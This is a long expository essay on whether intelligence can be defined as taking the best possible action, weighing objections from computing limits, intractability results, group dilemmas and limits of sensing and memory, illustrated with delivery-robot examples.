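# Can intelligence be defined as taking the best possible action? Objections from limited agents and from groups

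## What it means to define intelligence as the best possible action

Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory often define intelligent behaviour by how well a system's actions serve its goals, and leave open how the system works inside. On this view, an intelligent system acts well, and a perfectly intelligent one always takes the best action available to it. Russell and Norvig, in their widely adopted textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, call an ideal concept of intelligence "rationality", and count a system as rational if it does the "right thing" given what it knows.

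The idea is much older than computers. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces it from Aristotle's ethics through Antoine Arnauld's seventeenth-century work on choice under uncertainty and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism to decision theory, which Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into mathematical form. The economist Herbert Simon soon dissented. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he asked for a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. His objection concerns single agents with limited means, while a separate objection concerns groups, in which the best action for each member can be bad for all of them.

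### A robot and two routes

A delivery robot stands at a depot with a parcel and has two possible routes to the customer. The robot is an agent, meaning anything that receives percepts from an environment and acts on that environment. A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment (for the robot, a camera image, a position fix and a clock reading), and the percept history is all the percepts so far. This definition of an agent is deliberately broad. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, notes that even a pocket calculator fits it, though calling a calculator an agent would hardly help anyone understand how it works.

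A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible percept history. It is like a table that lists an action for each history, though for most agents the table would be infinite without a limit on the length of the histories. The policy describes the agent's behaviour from outside. Inside the agent, a program produces that behaviour by running on an architecture, which is the machine itself, with its fixed speed, memory, sensors and effectors. It is easy to write down a policy that no program on a given architecture could produce, and much of the later argument depends on this.

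Judging one action better than another also requires a utility function, which assigns each course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. In the robot example, utility is 60 minus the number of minutes the delivery takes. A task environment consists of an environment (or a weighted set of environments) and a utility function. When the agent is uncertain what will happen, its expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability.

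The canal path takes 10 minutes when a drawbridge is down and 40 when it is up. The road takes 20 minutes either way. Given the robot's evidence, the chance that the bridge is up is 40 per cent.

| Route | Utility if bridge is down (60%) | Utility if bridge is up (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 50 | 20 | 38 |
| Road | 40 | 40 | 40 |

### Three readings of "best"

Suppose the bridge is down this morning. The canal path is the best action by actual outcome, 50 to 40, but the road is the best by expected utility on the robot's evidence, 40 to 38. The two standards disagree on six mornings out of ten.

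In *Intelligent Agents*, the first version of their chapter, Russell and Norvig (1995) said that, as "a first approximation", the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful. The later version drops this definition. It gives the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell from an airliner at 33,000 feet. He was not irrational to cross, and no designer could build an agent that always takes the action that turns out best unless the agent could see the future.

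Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion with a different game. A questioner points to one $10 note after another, asks "Yes or No?" each time, and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter call that dumb luck, and they do not want a definition of intelligence to reward it.

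However, an agent judged by expected utility can still be at fault for not gathering information. *Intelligent Agents* points out that an agent that crosses a busy road without looking is irrational even if it does not perceive the oncoming truck, because looking first was an available action with a higher expected utility. Similarly, if a two-minute detour at the start would let the robot see the bridge, it can look and then take the quicker route. The trip then takes an average of 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 16 minutes, giving a utility of 44, which is better than choosing either route without looking.

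One can also apply "best" to a whole policy, scored across every situation the agent might meet. For a single agent that remembers everything and calculates instantly, this makes no difference, because the best policy takes the best action in expectation at every turn. It does make a difference when calculation takes time. Suppose the robot no longer has the lookout but has a stored timetable from which it could work out for certain whether the bridge is down, and the calculation takes 8 minutes. If it calculates every morning, deliveries take 18 minutes on bridge-down days and 28 on the others, an average of 22. If it always takes the road without calculating, they take 20. The better policy is therefore to take the road, even though on six mornings in ten the robot's own data imply that the canal path is quicker.

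In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) thinks that for machines with finite speed and memory, the only answerable question is about standing rules: which configuration will do best on average over the decisions a machine will face. He argues that it is confused to ask which single action is rational for a machine that cannot work out the rational action. Philosophers had already moved from judging acts to judging rules, but according to Russell and Subramanian, they did so because of conflicts between individual and social rationality and did not consider the difficulty of computation.

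### Who defines intelligence this way

Stuart Russell defines intelligence as "the ability to act successfully", and says that thinking correctly or learning quickly matter because they serve that end. He equates this with what economists call rationality and control theorists call optimal control, and regards it as in some sense the right account of what people want intelligence to be. But in the same talk he rejects utility maximisation as the goal of AI, arguing that no machine can achieve it even in chess.

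Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome, with no allowance for coming close. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* specifies that, for each possible percept history, the agent should choose the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure (the chapter's term for a utility function), given its evidence and built-in knowledge.

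Yet the same chapter treats intelligence as a matter of degree when it discusses insects. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest still mimes plugging the entrance with it. The sphex wasp, which the chapter calls "slightly more intelligent", checks its burrow before dragging a caterpillar inside. But if an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, dozens of times over. Neither insect maximises anything in these conditions, but comparing their intelligence still makes sense. So although "rational" in the textbook means doing the best possible, "intelligent" can also be used to compare agents that fall short of that.

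In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and adds that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" excludes purely physical improvements, so fitting the robot with faster wheels would improve its deliveries without making it more intelligent. Asked for a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

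Legg and Hutter also treat intelligence as a matter of degree. They collected ten definitions, mostly from psychologists, and found in them an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. They conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn this into a number by averaging an agent's performance over all computable environments. An agent can score respectably on this scale without ever taking the best action. The system Newell and Simon (1976) describe in their Turing Award lecture has limited processing resources, generates candidate solutions one at a time, and is intelligent to the extent that it generates promising candidates early.

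The strict definition of intelligence as optimal action is thus less common than its reputation suggests. Besides the textbook's rational agent, the clearest case is Jon Doyle's 1983 proposal, which Russell and Subramanian report, to define AI itself as the computational study of rational behaviour. Proof that no agent attains the optimum would refute the strict definition, but not the claim that more successful agents are more intelligent. To refute that claim, a critic would also have to show that nobody can say what success is.

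### The definition as a formula

In its strict form the definition is what decision theorists call perfect rationality: always taking the action with the highest expected utility given the percepts so far, with no allowance for the cost of working it out. Write *h* for the percept history, *A* for the set of available actions, *w* for a possible course of events and *U* for the utility function. The best action is then

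$$a^*(h) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{w} P(w \mid h, a)\, U(w)$$

where P(w | h, a) is the probability that events take course *w* if an agent with history *h* does *a*, assuming that it goes on to choose by the same rule. "Arg max" picks out the action for which the sum is largest. Russell and Subramanian state the same idea for whole policies: score each policy by the utility of the events it produces in each environment, weight the environments by their probability, and take the policy with the highest total. The architecture appears nowhere in either version. A pocket computer and a data centre with the same sensors and effectors get the same instructions.

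"The best possible action" doesn't identify a particular action until someone specifies the actions available to the agent, its percepts, and the prior knowledge it uses to turn percepts into probabilities. A robot's best route, for example, depends on whether it can climb stairs. Prior knowledge matters too. *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and sucks up any dirt it finds. This policy is optimal if the machine has the map built in; otherwise, the machine should explore.

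Which action is best depends on when the agent must act and how much of the future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned about 90 and the second about 36. At these rates, the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on, so which agent did better depends on how many cycles are counted.

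The utility function is easy to get wrong. If a designer scores the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, the optimal policy is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean it again. If the designer awards points for clean squares and subtracts a point for every move, the sensible-looking policy of shuttling between the squares becomes irrational once both are clean.

Last, the definition must specify whose utility function *U* is. Russell and Subramanian place it outside the agent, as the statement of the designer's problem, and *Intelligent Agents* warns against letting an agent grade itself, since it could then achieve a perfect score by deceiving itself. But animals and people have no designer. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on the reinforcement-learning researcher's reply to McCarthy, records a solution Sutton borrowed from the philosopher Daniel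 Dennett, which is that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. This test is workable, but it makes whether a system has its own goal depend partly on who is observing it. A householder can usefully treat a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, while the engineer who repairs it needs to understand its mechanism.

### Four objections

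Two of the objections concern the meaning of "best". One is that the word is incomplete, and the other is that it gives conflicting answers in groups. According to the remaining two, a real agent could not meet the standard even if "best" has a meaning.

The charge of incompleteness runs as follows.

1. An action is best only relative to a set of available actions, a body of evidence, a time and somebody's utility function.
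2. The phrase "the best possible action" fixes none of these.
3. Different choices of them make different actions best for the same agent in the same place.
4. Therefore the phrase alone does not determine which behaviour is intelligent.

The vacuum cleaner is enough to establish the third premise, and I see no good way of denying the others.

A defender of the definition can accept this conclusion and specify the task environment, which *Intelligent Agents* makes the designer's first step. For an automated taxi, the chapter lists a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip and maximum profits as goals, and notes that they conflict, so somebody must set the trade-offs. This defines intelligence relative to a task environment. It is enough for calling an agent intelligent at driving this taxi under these trade-offs, but not for calling it intelligent outright.

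The objection from computing time grants that someone has filled in the formula.

1. Under the strict definition, an intelligent agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at the moment the action is due.
2. An agent can do this reliably only by computing, and computing takes time.
3. In all but simple environments, the computation takes longer than the agent has.
4. Some agents in such environments are intelligent.
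5. Therefore intelligence is not the taking of the best action.

Chess is the usual evidence for the third premise. A program that searches the game to its end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and it would lose on the clock. Such problems are called intractable, which means they can be solved in principle, but not by any method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Delay can also ruin easier decisions. An essay published by Edge gives the example of someone who needs more than a few seconds to decide to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car.

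The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an agent can sometimes have the right response built in and compute almost nothing. Russell and Norvig note that recoiling from a hot stove usually works better than a slower action chosen after careful thought. The critic has to show that no set of built-in responses would cover the environment in question. The fourth premise does not count against people who take the definition to mean degrees of success. Russell and Norvig call perfect rationality infeasible in complicated environments but keep it as a starting point for analysis.

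The regress objection is aimed at an obvious repair to the definition, which is to count thinking time against an action's value. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs".

1. If deliberation is costly, the best choice is a combination of an amount of deliberation and an action.
2. Finding the best combination is itself a computation, with a cost of its own.
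3. To act for the best with all costs counted, the agent must first settle how much of that further computation to do.
4. The same holds at every level above.
5. Therefore no agent can choose the best action, all costs counted, by deliberating about it.

The robot with the timetable should skip its 8-minute sum, but to find that out it has to compare 22 minutes with 20, which also takes time. Russell and Subramanian say that such comparisons take time, and that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. An engineer can stop the regress with a fixed rule, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead. Such rules work in practice, but they don't guarantee the best action, which the definition requires. A more ambitious reply is that the designer, rather than the agent, should do the optimising, by looking for the best program the machine can run.

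The objection from groups applies even to agents with unlimited computation. Suppose two robots reach a narrow gate together, and each can queue or push in. If both queue, each takes 15 minutes to get through. If both push in, they jam and each takes 25. If only one pushes in, it takes 10 and the other takes 30. Each robot therefore saves 5 minutes by pushing in, whatever the other does.

1. If the utility function is a robot's own delivery time, the best action for each robot is to push in.
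2. When both do so, each takes 25 minutes instead of the 15 that both could have had.
3. The pair also counts as an agent, with its total delivery time as its utility function, and the best action for the pair is that both queue.
4. Therefore the definition makes the same move best for the robot and wrong for the pair, and contains no rule for choosing between the two verdicts.

The payoffs have the form of the Prisoners' Dilemma, game theory's standard example of conflict between individual and joint interests. Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Under the loose notion of an agent, a fleet counts as one just as a robot does, since it also takes in information and acts. A critic of the premise can answer that the two robots share no program and cannot act as one, so nobody can take the action "both queue". That answer fails if one company owns both robots and writes their software,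 and the company then has good reason to call it a mistake to push in.

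## Defined, computable and feasible: what an intractability argument has to show

Critics of the strict definition can support the objection from computing time with theorems, which show that finding the best action is intractable in several kinds of environment. But the theorems are about general problems, while the objection is about particular agents with deadlines. To get from one to the other, a critic needs an argument like this:

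1. The best action is well defined in every situation of some unlimited family.
2. No program finds the best action in all of them within a time that stays manageable as the situations grow.
3. Some agent that people rightly call intelligent meets situations from this family, including large and hard ones.
4. The agent has no other route to the best action, such as a stored answer.
5. Therefore the agent sometimes fails to take the best action, and the strict definition wrongly denies that it is intelligent.

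### Four properties

A rule for choosing the best action is well defined if, in every situation, at least one action has the highest expected utility. This usually holds when the agent has a finite number of actions, but it can fail when there are infinitely many. If a player may name any positive whole number *n* and receives 1 − 1/*n* dollars, the next number up always pays more, so no choice is best.

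The rule is computable if some program gives the best action in every situation, however long it takes. Suppose an agent reads the text of a computer program and bets on whether that program will ever stop running. One of the two bets is right in every case, so the best action is well defined. Yet Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program bets correctly every time. (Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is uncomputable too.)

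The rule is tractable only if some program can compute it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, the size of the situation's description. If the time grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>, doubling *n* multiplies the time by eight, whereas if it grows as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, adding one to *n* doubles the time.

An action is feasible if some program on the given architecture produces it when it is due. The delivery robot's timetable calculation takes 8 minutes, so it is useless if the robot must choose a route within 5, even if complexity theorists would call the calculation easy. An agent has what Russell and Subramanian call "calculative rationality" if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began to think. Such an agent shows that the rule is computable, but its answer may come far too late to use.

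Chess has a well-defined best move that nobody can find by full search. Backward induction defines it by working back from the end of the game. Every checkmate is labelled a loss for the player who is mated. A position is then labelled a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. This step repeats until no new labels appear, and any position left without one is a draw. The best move is one that keeps the best result the player can force. This assumes a perfect opponent; against a weak one, a trap may have a higher expected utility. The procedure is simple and certain to finish, but chess has far too many positions for any real machine to carry it out.

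Strictly speaking, ordinary chess isn't intractable. The board has a fixed size, so a finite table could hold the best move for every position, and a program with that table would answer almost at once, but nobody can build the table. Only an infinite family of problems can be intractable, such as chess-like games on larger and larger boards. It makes even less sense to call the best action in one particular situation intractable, because there is a program that just prints that action, and it answers immediately. A critic who argues from chess should therefore claim that perfect play is infeasible, which depends on facts about machines as well as on mathematics.

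### A huge search space can be easy to search

An enormous number of possible solutions does not by itself make a problem intractable, though people often infer that it does. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible percepts, and acts once before its first percept and once after each percept. Over three steps it can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 percept histories. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions for each history, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 histories and 2<sup>1023</sup> policies, a number with 308 digits.

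No machine could try every policy, but it may not have to. Suppose that each percept reveals the full state of the environment, that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and that utility is the sum of the rewards from each step. Then dynamic programming finds the best policy quickly. It starts at the last step and finds the best action in each state. It then moves back one step at a time, valuing each action as its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, which it has already calculated. With ten steps, two states and two actions, it calculates at most 40 values. In general, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states.

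This makes the problem tractable in the number of states, but the number of states can also grow exponentially. A robot's list of 50 parcels, each delivered or not, has 2<sup>50</sup> possible states, about a million billion. In chess, backward induction takes little computation per position, but there are too many positions. Whether a problem counts as tractable therefore depends on whether we measure its size by the number of states or by the length of a compact description.

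### Hidden information and divided agents

When an agent cannot see everything, the best policy can be hard to find even if the task is simple and has few states. Imagine a robot that walks down a corridor past 300 switches and sets each one up or down, with no turning back. At the far end, an inspector holds a card drawn at random that morning from a pile of 1,000. Each card lists positions for three different switches (for example, 4 up, 17 down and 230 up), and the robot passes if at least one of the three switches on the inspector's card is set as listed. The robot knows every card in the pile but not which one was drawn.

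If the robot sees the inspector's card on the way in, the task is trivial, because it can set one of the listed switches correctly and ignore the rest. A policy in this version assigns an action to each of 300,000 combinations of card and switch, so there are 2<sup>300,000</sup> policies. If the card stays hidden, there are only 2<sup>300</sup>, but the robot can be sure of passing only if one setting of the switches satisfies all 1,000 cards. Finding out whether such a setting exists can be very hard, even though this version has far fewer policies.

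Computer scientists call the hidden-card question 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, just as you can check a switch setting against the pile. It is also NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would yield one for all of them. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.

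The environment has to track only which card the inspector holds, whether the robot has already satisfied it, and which switch comes next, which makes about 600,000 states. Dynamic programming could handle that many if the robot could see them, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of states.

The problem gets harder if a visitor sets every other switch at random while the robot watches. The robot can then be sure of passing only if it has an answer to every possible sequence of the visitor's choices. Deciding whether it does is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most experts think it includes much more.

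Splitting an agent in two can also turn an easy task into a hard one. Suppose two robots are in separate rooms. Each is told the name of a town and raises a flag in one of three colours. The two towns are either the same or joined directly by a road. The robots win if they show the same colour for the same town and different colours for neighbouring towns. A single controller who heard both names could do this easily. Two robots that cannot communicate need a plan, and a plan that always wins exists only if every town on the map can be given one of the three colours so that no two neighbours match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is another standard NP-hard problem, even though each robot acts only once.

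In the hidden-card and two-room tasks, the only hard part is finding the plan. Once someone has found a winning switch setting, the robot can use it without calculating anything. So these results don't yet show that an agent must fail, since evolution, training or a designer may have supplied the setting beforehand.

### Acting as if one had calculated

The strict definition doesn't specify how an agent arrives at its action. A defender can therefore say that an intelligent agent acts as if it had worked out the best action, whatever process it actually uses. Psychologists have argued over this reply in debates about rational analysis, a method that John Anderson introduced in 1990. An analyst specifies an organism's goals and environment, derives the optimal behaviour, and tests whether the organism behaves that way. The method has predicted human behaviour well in tasks from word recognition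 to memory retrieval, but many of the functions it yields are NP-hard to compute.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford answered that this doesn't matter, because people can behave optimally without doing the optimising calculations, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues examined five things that "as if" might mean in the claim that people behave as if they did these calculations, and concluded that none removes the problem.

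It might mean that the body produces the optimal result by some physical process other than computation. People have claimed this of soap films, which supposedly form the shortest network connecting a set of points, and of folding proteins. According to van Rooij and colleagues, none of these claims has survived scrutiny. They add that even quantum computers and analogue neural networks cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, though this too is conjectured, not proven.

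NP-hardness applies to algorithms of every kind, so it also doesn't help to suppose that the brain computes the optimum unconsciously, by processes unlike a textbook calculation. Modellers sometimes object that their simulations of such processes run fast and perform well. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the simulations can do both only on some of the inputs the theory is supposed to cover.

A more promising idea is that evolution or learning did the work in advance. If evolution only selected the right function, the organism still has to compute that function for each new input. If evolution stored the answer to every input, nothing is left to compute, and reflexes may work this way. But people understand sentences that nobody has said before and sort objects that none of their ancestors saw. The number of such inputs is unlimited, so a finite store cannot hold an answer to each.

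"As if" could also mean that people use heuristics, quick methods that often give the optimal answer but sometimes don't. If P ≠ NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard function must go wrong on infinitely many inputs, because if there were only finitely many exceptions, one could add a list of their correct answers and have a fast exact method. The two predict different behaviour on those inputs, so if people follow the heuristic, the heuristic describes them rather than the optimal function.

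The remaining possibility is that people approximate the optimum, with some guaranteed limit on their error. This sometimes works well. If the corridor robot flips a coin at each switch, it satisfies any given card with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of three switches fails. It does this without planning, even when nobody can find the best setting. But its choices needn't resemble the best ones. They match any particular optimal setting at about half of the switches, and the chance that they match it at every switch is one in 2<sup>300</sup>.

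Van Rooij and colleagues therefore distinguish approximations that are close in value from those that are close in structure and those that have a high probability of being exactly right. They cite proofs that approximating can be as hard as solving exactly, including results that Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij discussed in 2011 for the probabilistic models common in psychology. For example, calculating probabilities in a network of interdependent variables and approximating them are both NP-hard. For some models, even finding an explanation of the evidence that is guaranteed to have a probability above zero is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that approximation may work, but say that anyone who relies on it has to show that it works for the function in question.

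This debate is about theories of how people actually behave, so it bears only indirectly on the definition of intelligence. No known mechanism could make humans perfectly rational across an NP-hard family of situations, and anyone who claims that they are can't avoid this objection by leaving the mechanism unspecified. The objection doesn't apply to someone who offers the definition purely as a standard, because they aren't claiming that anyone behaves that way.

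### Hard in general, easy in practice

Van Rooij and colleagues think rational analysis can survive if its theories cover fewer inputs. Birds cannot fly in every conceivable storm, and a theory of flight doesn't need to imply that they can. A function may likewise be NP-hard over all possible inputs but tractable over those an organism normally meets. People would then behave as if they computed the general function, but only within that normal range.

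For example, suppose that 290 of the corridor's switches appear in only one position on all the cards that mention them. The robot loses nothing by setting those switches that way. It then has to try only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 settings of the other ten against 1,000 cards, which takes about a million checks. Problems of this type are called fixed-parameter tractable. The running time may grow very quickly with one quantity (here, the number of switches that appear in both positions), but if that quantity stays small, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the whole problem.

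Limiting each card to two switches instead of three also makes every pile easy. A polynomial-time method then always finds a setting that satisfies all the cards, if one exists. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, uses this fact to warn against the common mistake of concluding that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a hard class. The problem may have extra structure that makes it easy.

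NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that every fast method fails on some inputs, but a fast method may still succeed on nearly all the inputs anyone cares about. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing now deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would have brought, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an undated forum post, makes the stronger claim that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human capabilities, since it mainly describes fully general solutions as problems grow without limit.

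That goes too far, as public-key encryption shows. Anyone may know the key that locks a message, and that key mathematically determines the one that unlocks it. A perfectly rational agent, whose calculations take no time or resources, would therefore read an intercepted message at once. Real codebreakers cannot, and with a well-made code, typical messages seem to be hard to read, not just rare ones. If the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, the critic's argument works here, because the best action is well defined but no feasible program finds it, and nobody thinks a mathematician unintelligent for failing to read the message.

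Russell and Subramanian report that Levesque and Brachman suggested in 1987 that researchers limit the complexity of the environment so that an agent can compute the best action in time. Doyle and Patil argued strongly against this in 1991. The restriction may be sensible for engineering a particular machine, but if it is used to defend the strict definition, the definition would apply only in environments simple enough for some agent to act perfectly in them.

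### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to carry an intractability result all the way to a conclusion about real machines. They claim to prove that it is intractable to create systems with human-like or human-level cognition. Their target is human-like behaviour rather than the best action, but the argument makes the same move from a general problem to a particular one.

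They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She can also draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with what humans do in them, free of errors and bias. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves somewhat like a human. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *H<sub>s</sub>* the set of behaviours that humans might show in situation *s*. A random choice is human-like with probability |*H<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*|, and the program must beat that by a small margin:

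$$P\big(A(s) \in H_s\big) - \frac{|H_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The situation *s* comes from the same source as the samples, and *n* is the number of bits that describe it. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some polynomial. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and the probability of success may also shrink within the same limit. In the proof, every candidate program runs quickly, so any hardness comes from finding the program.

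The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. A solver receives samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this several times and keep the best program. It would then answer "perfect" if that program beat chance and "chance" otherwise. A fast learning method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

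Van Rooij and colleagues infer that human-level AI is not inevitable, and that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy". They say that when such systems look human-like, nobody has tested them rigorously enough.

Guerzhoy objects that the task is described as learning from samples of human behaviour, while the proof allows samples from any source that a program can sample in polynomial time. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail on Hirahara's samples, and then the contradiction would not arise. The proof shows only that no fast method learns from every such source, and researchers have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

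He backs this up with a reductio. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The argument would then prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have been doing since 2012, or even to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

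The low pass mark was meant to strengthen the theorem, but it makes the gap easier to see. A random string of bits almost never describes something a person would do, whereas staying silent and still is a normal response in a fair share of human situations. A program that always stayed silent and still would probably beat chance by the required margin. So the formal task looks trivial for human behaviour itself, and the hardness comes from other sources of data that the proof also has to cover.

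Guerzhoy is unconvinced by one possible repair to the proof, which is that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour contains functions nobody can learn. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random pad and the pad is missing from the data, no learner can predict the output, but that is hardly an interesting failure to be human-like. He also doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. A successful proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for certain patterns, which can make a task easy even if a blind search would be hopeless. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is tractable.

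Van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* again describes AI systems as decoys, relying on the 2024 paper. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeats his objection and adds an argument from evolution. He argues that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A defender of the proof could answer that evolution solved only one case of a general problem, and hard problems have easy cases, but engineers also need to solve only one case.

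### What a hardness proof takes for granted

A proof that the best action is hard to find has to start from a definition of the best action. In the corridor, the best action is to choose a setting that satisfies as many cards as possible. This definition is clear for every pile, including piles for which nobody will ever find such a setting. An intractability proof therefore cannot show that "best" is meaningless or incomplete, and a critic would need a separate argument for that.

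An intractability argument also does not refute definitions that treat intelligence as a matter of degree. One does not need to know the optimum to send two robots through the corridor a thousand times each and see which passes more often.

The strict definition has a bigger problem, because it counts an agent as intelligent only if the agent reached the optimum, and often nobody can tell whether it did. If the robot's setting satisfies all 1,000 cards, an observer can check them and see that no setting does better. If it satisfies 990, the observer may have no feasible way to find out whether 991 was possible. If 990 was the maximum, the robot counts as intelligent under the strict definition, even if nobody can establish that.

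## Limits of sensing and memory

An agent that calculated instantly would escape every objection about computing time, but it would still have to act on what its sensors deliver and what its memory keeps. The objection from sensors goes like this:

1. Two agents can be in the same place, with the same goal and the same available actions, but have different sensors.
2. Their percepts then differ, and so do their estimates of what each action will lead to.
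3. The action with the highest expected utility can therefore be different for each agent.
4. So a situation has no single best action, and "taking the best action" doesn't pick out one way of behaving in it as intelligent.

### The reply that "best" is relative to percepts

Suppose two delivery robots are at the depot and only one has a camera that can see the drawbridge. On a morning when the bridge is down, the robot with the camera should take the canal path, but the other, which knows only the odds that the bridge is down, should take the road.

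Defenders of the definition accept all this and answer that an action is best relative to a percept history. Russell and Subramanian build this answer into their formal definition of an environment, which includes a "perceptual filter function" that turns each state of the world into the percept the agent receives. A robot with a better camera has a different filter, so formally it is in a different environment. The two robots at the depot are therefore in different situations, although they are in the same place. The critic's premises can all be true without showing that any one situation lacks a best action.

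The reply works, but it means that how much an agent can perceive doesn't affect whether it counts as rational. Over many mornings, the robot with the camera averages a utility of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46, and the other averages 40. Both count as perfectly rational, and so would a robot with no sensors that always took the road. Anyone who thinks keen senses are part of intelligence will find this wrong. But McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, which excludes faster wheels and seems to exclude sharper lenses for the same reason. The definition also lets us say that an agent made good use of poor information, which is useful.

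### Two positions that look the same

A robot's memory is harder to deal with in this way. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a charger in the middle cell and a wall at each end. The robot starts at one end and should reach the charger in as few steps as possible. Its only sensor reports whether it is on the charger, so the two ends look identical. It has to go right from the left end and left from the right end. If it goes the wrong way, it bumps into the wall and stays where it is.

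Suppose that the robot has no memory. It gets the same percept whenever it has to move, so a designer can set only the probability *p* that it goes right. From the left end, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so the robot needs 1/*p* steps on average. From the right end it needs 1/(1 − *p*). If it starts at the left end with probability *q*, the overall average is

$$\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

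This is smallest when *p*/(1 − *p*) equals the square root of *q*/(1 − *q*). With equal starting chances, the best *p* is 1/2, and the robot takes 2 steps on average. If the chance of starting at the left end is 0.9, the best *p* is 3/4, and the average is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 steps. Matching the odds by going right nine times in ten would average 2 steps, no better than a fair coin. If the robot always starts at the left end, the best *p* is 1, and it takes one step.

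The robot's percepts are the same in all three cases, so "relative to the percept history" has to include the prior probabilities. Defenders can easily add those.

One bit of memory changes the figures, because the robot can then go right first, record that it has done so, and go left if it is still not on the charger.

| Robot | Average steps, equal starting chances | Average steps, 0.9 chance of left end |
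|---|---|---|
| Sees which end it is at | 1 | 1 |
| Has one bit of memory | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| No memory, chooses at random with the best *p* | 2 | 1.6 |
| No memory, always goes the same way | infinite | infinite |

The averages in the last row are infinite because a robot that always goes right never leaves the right end.

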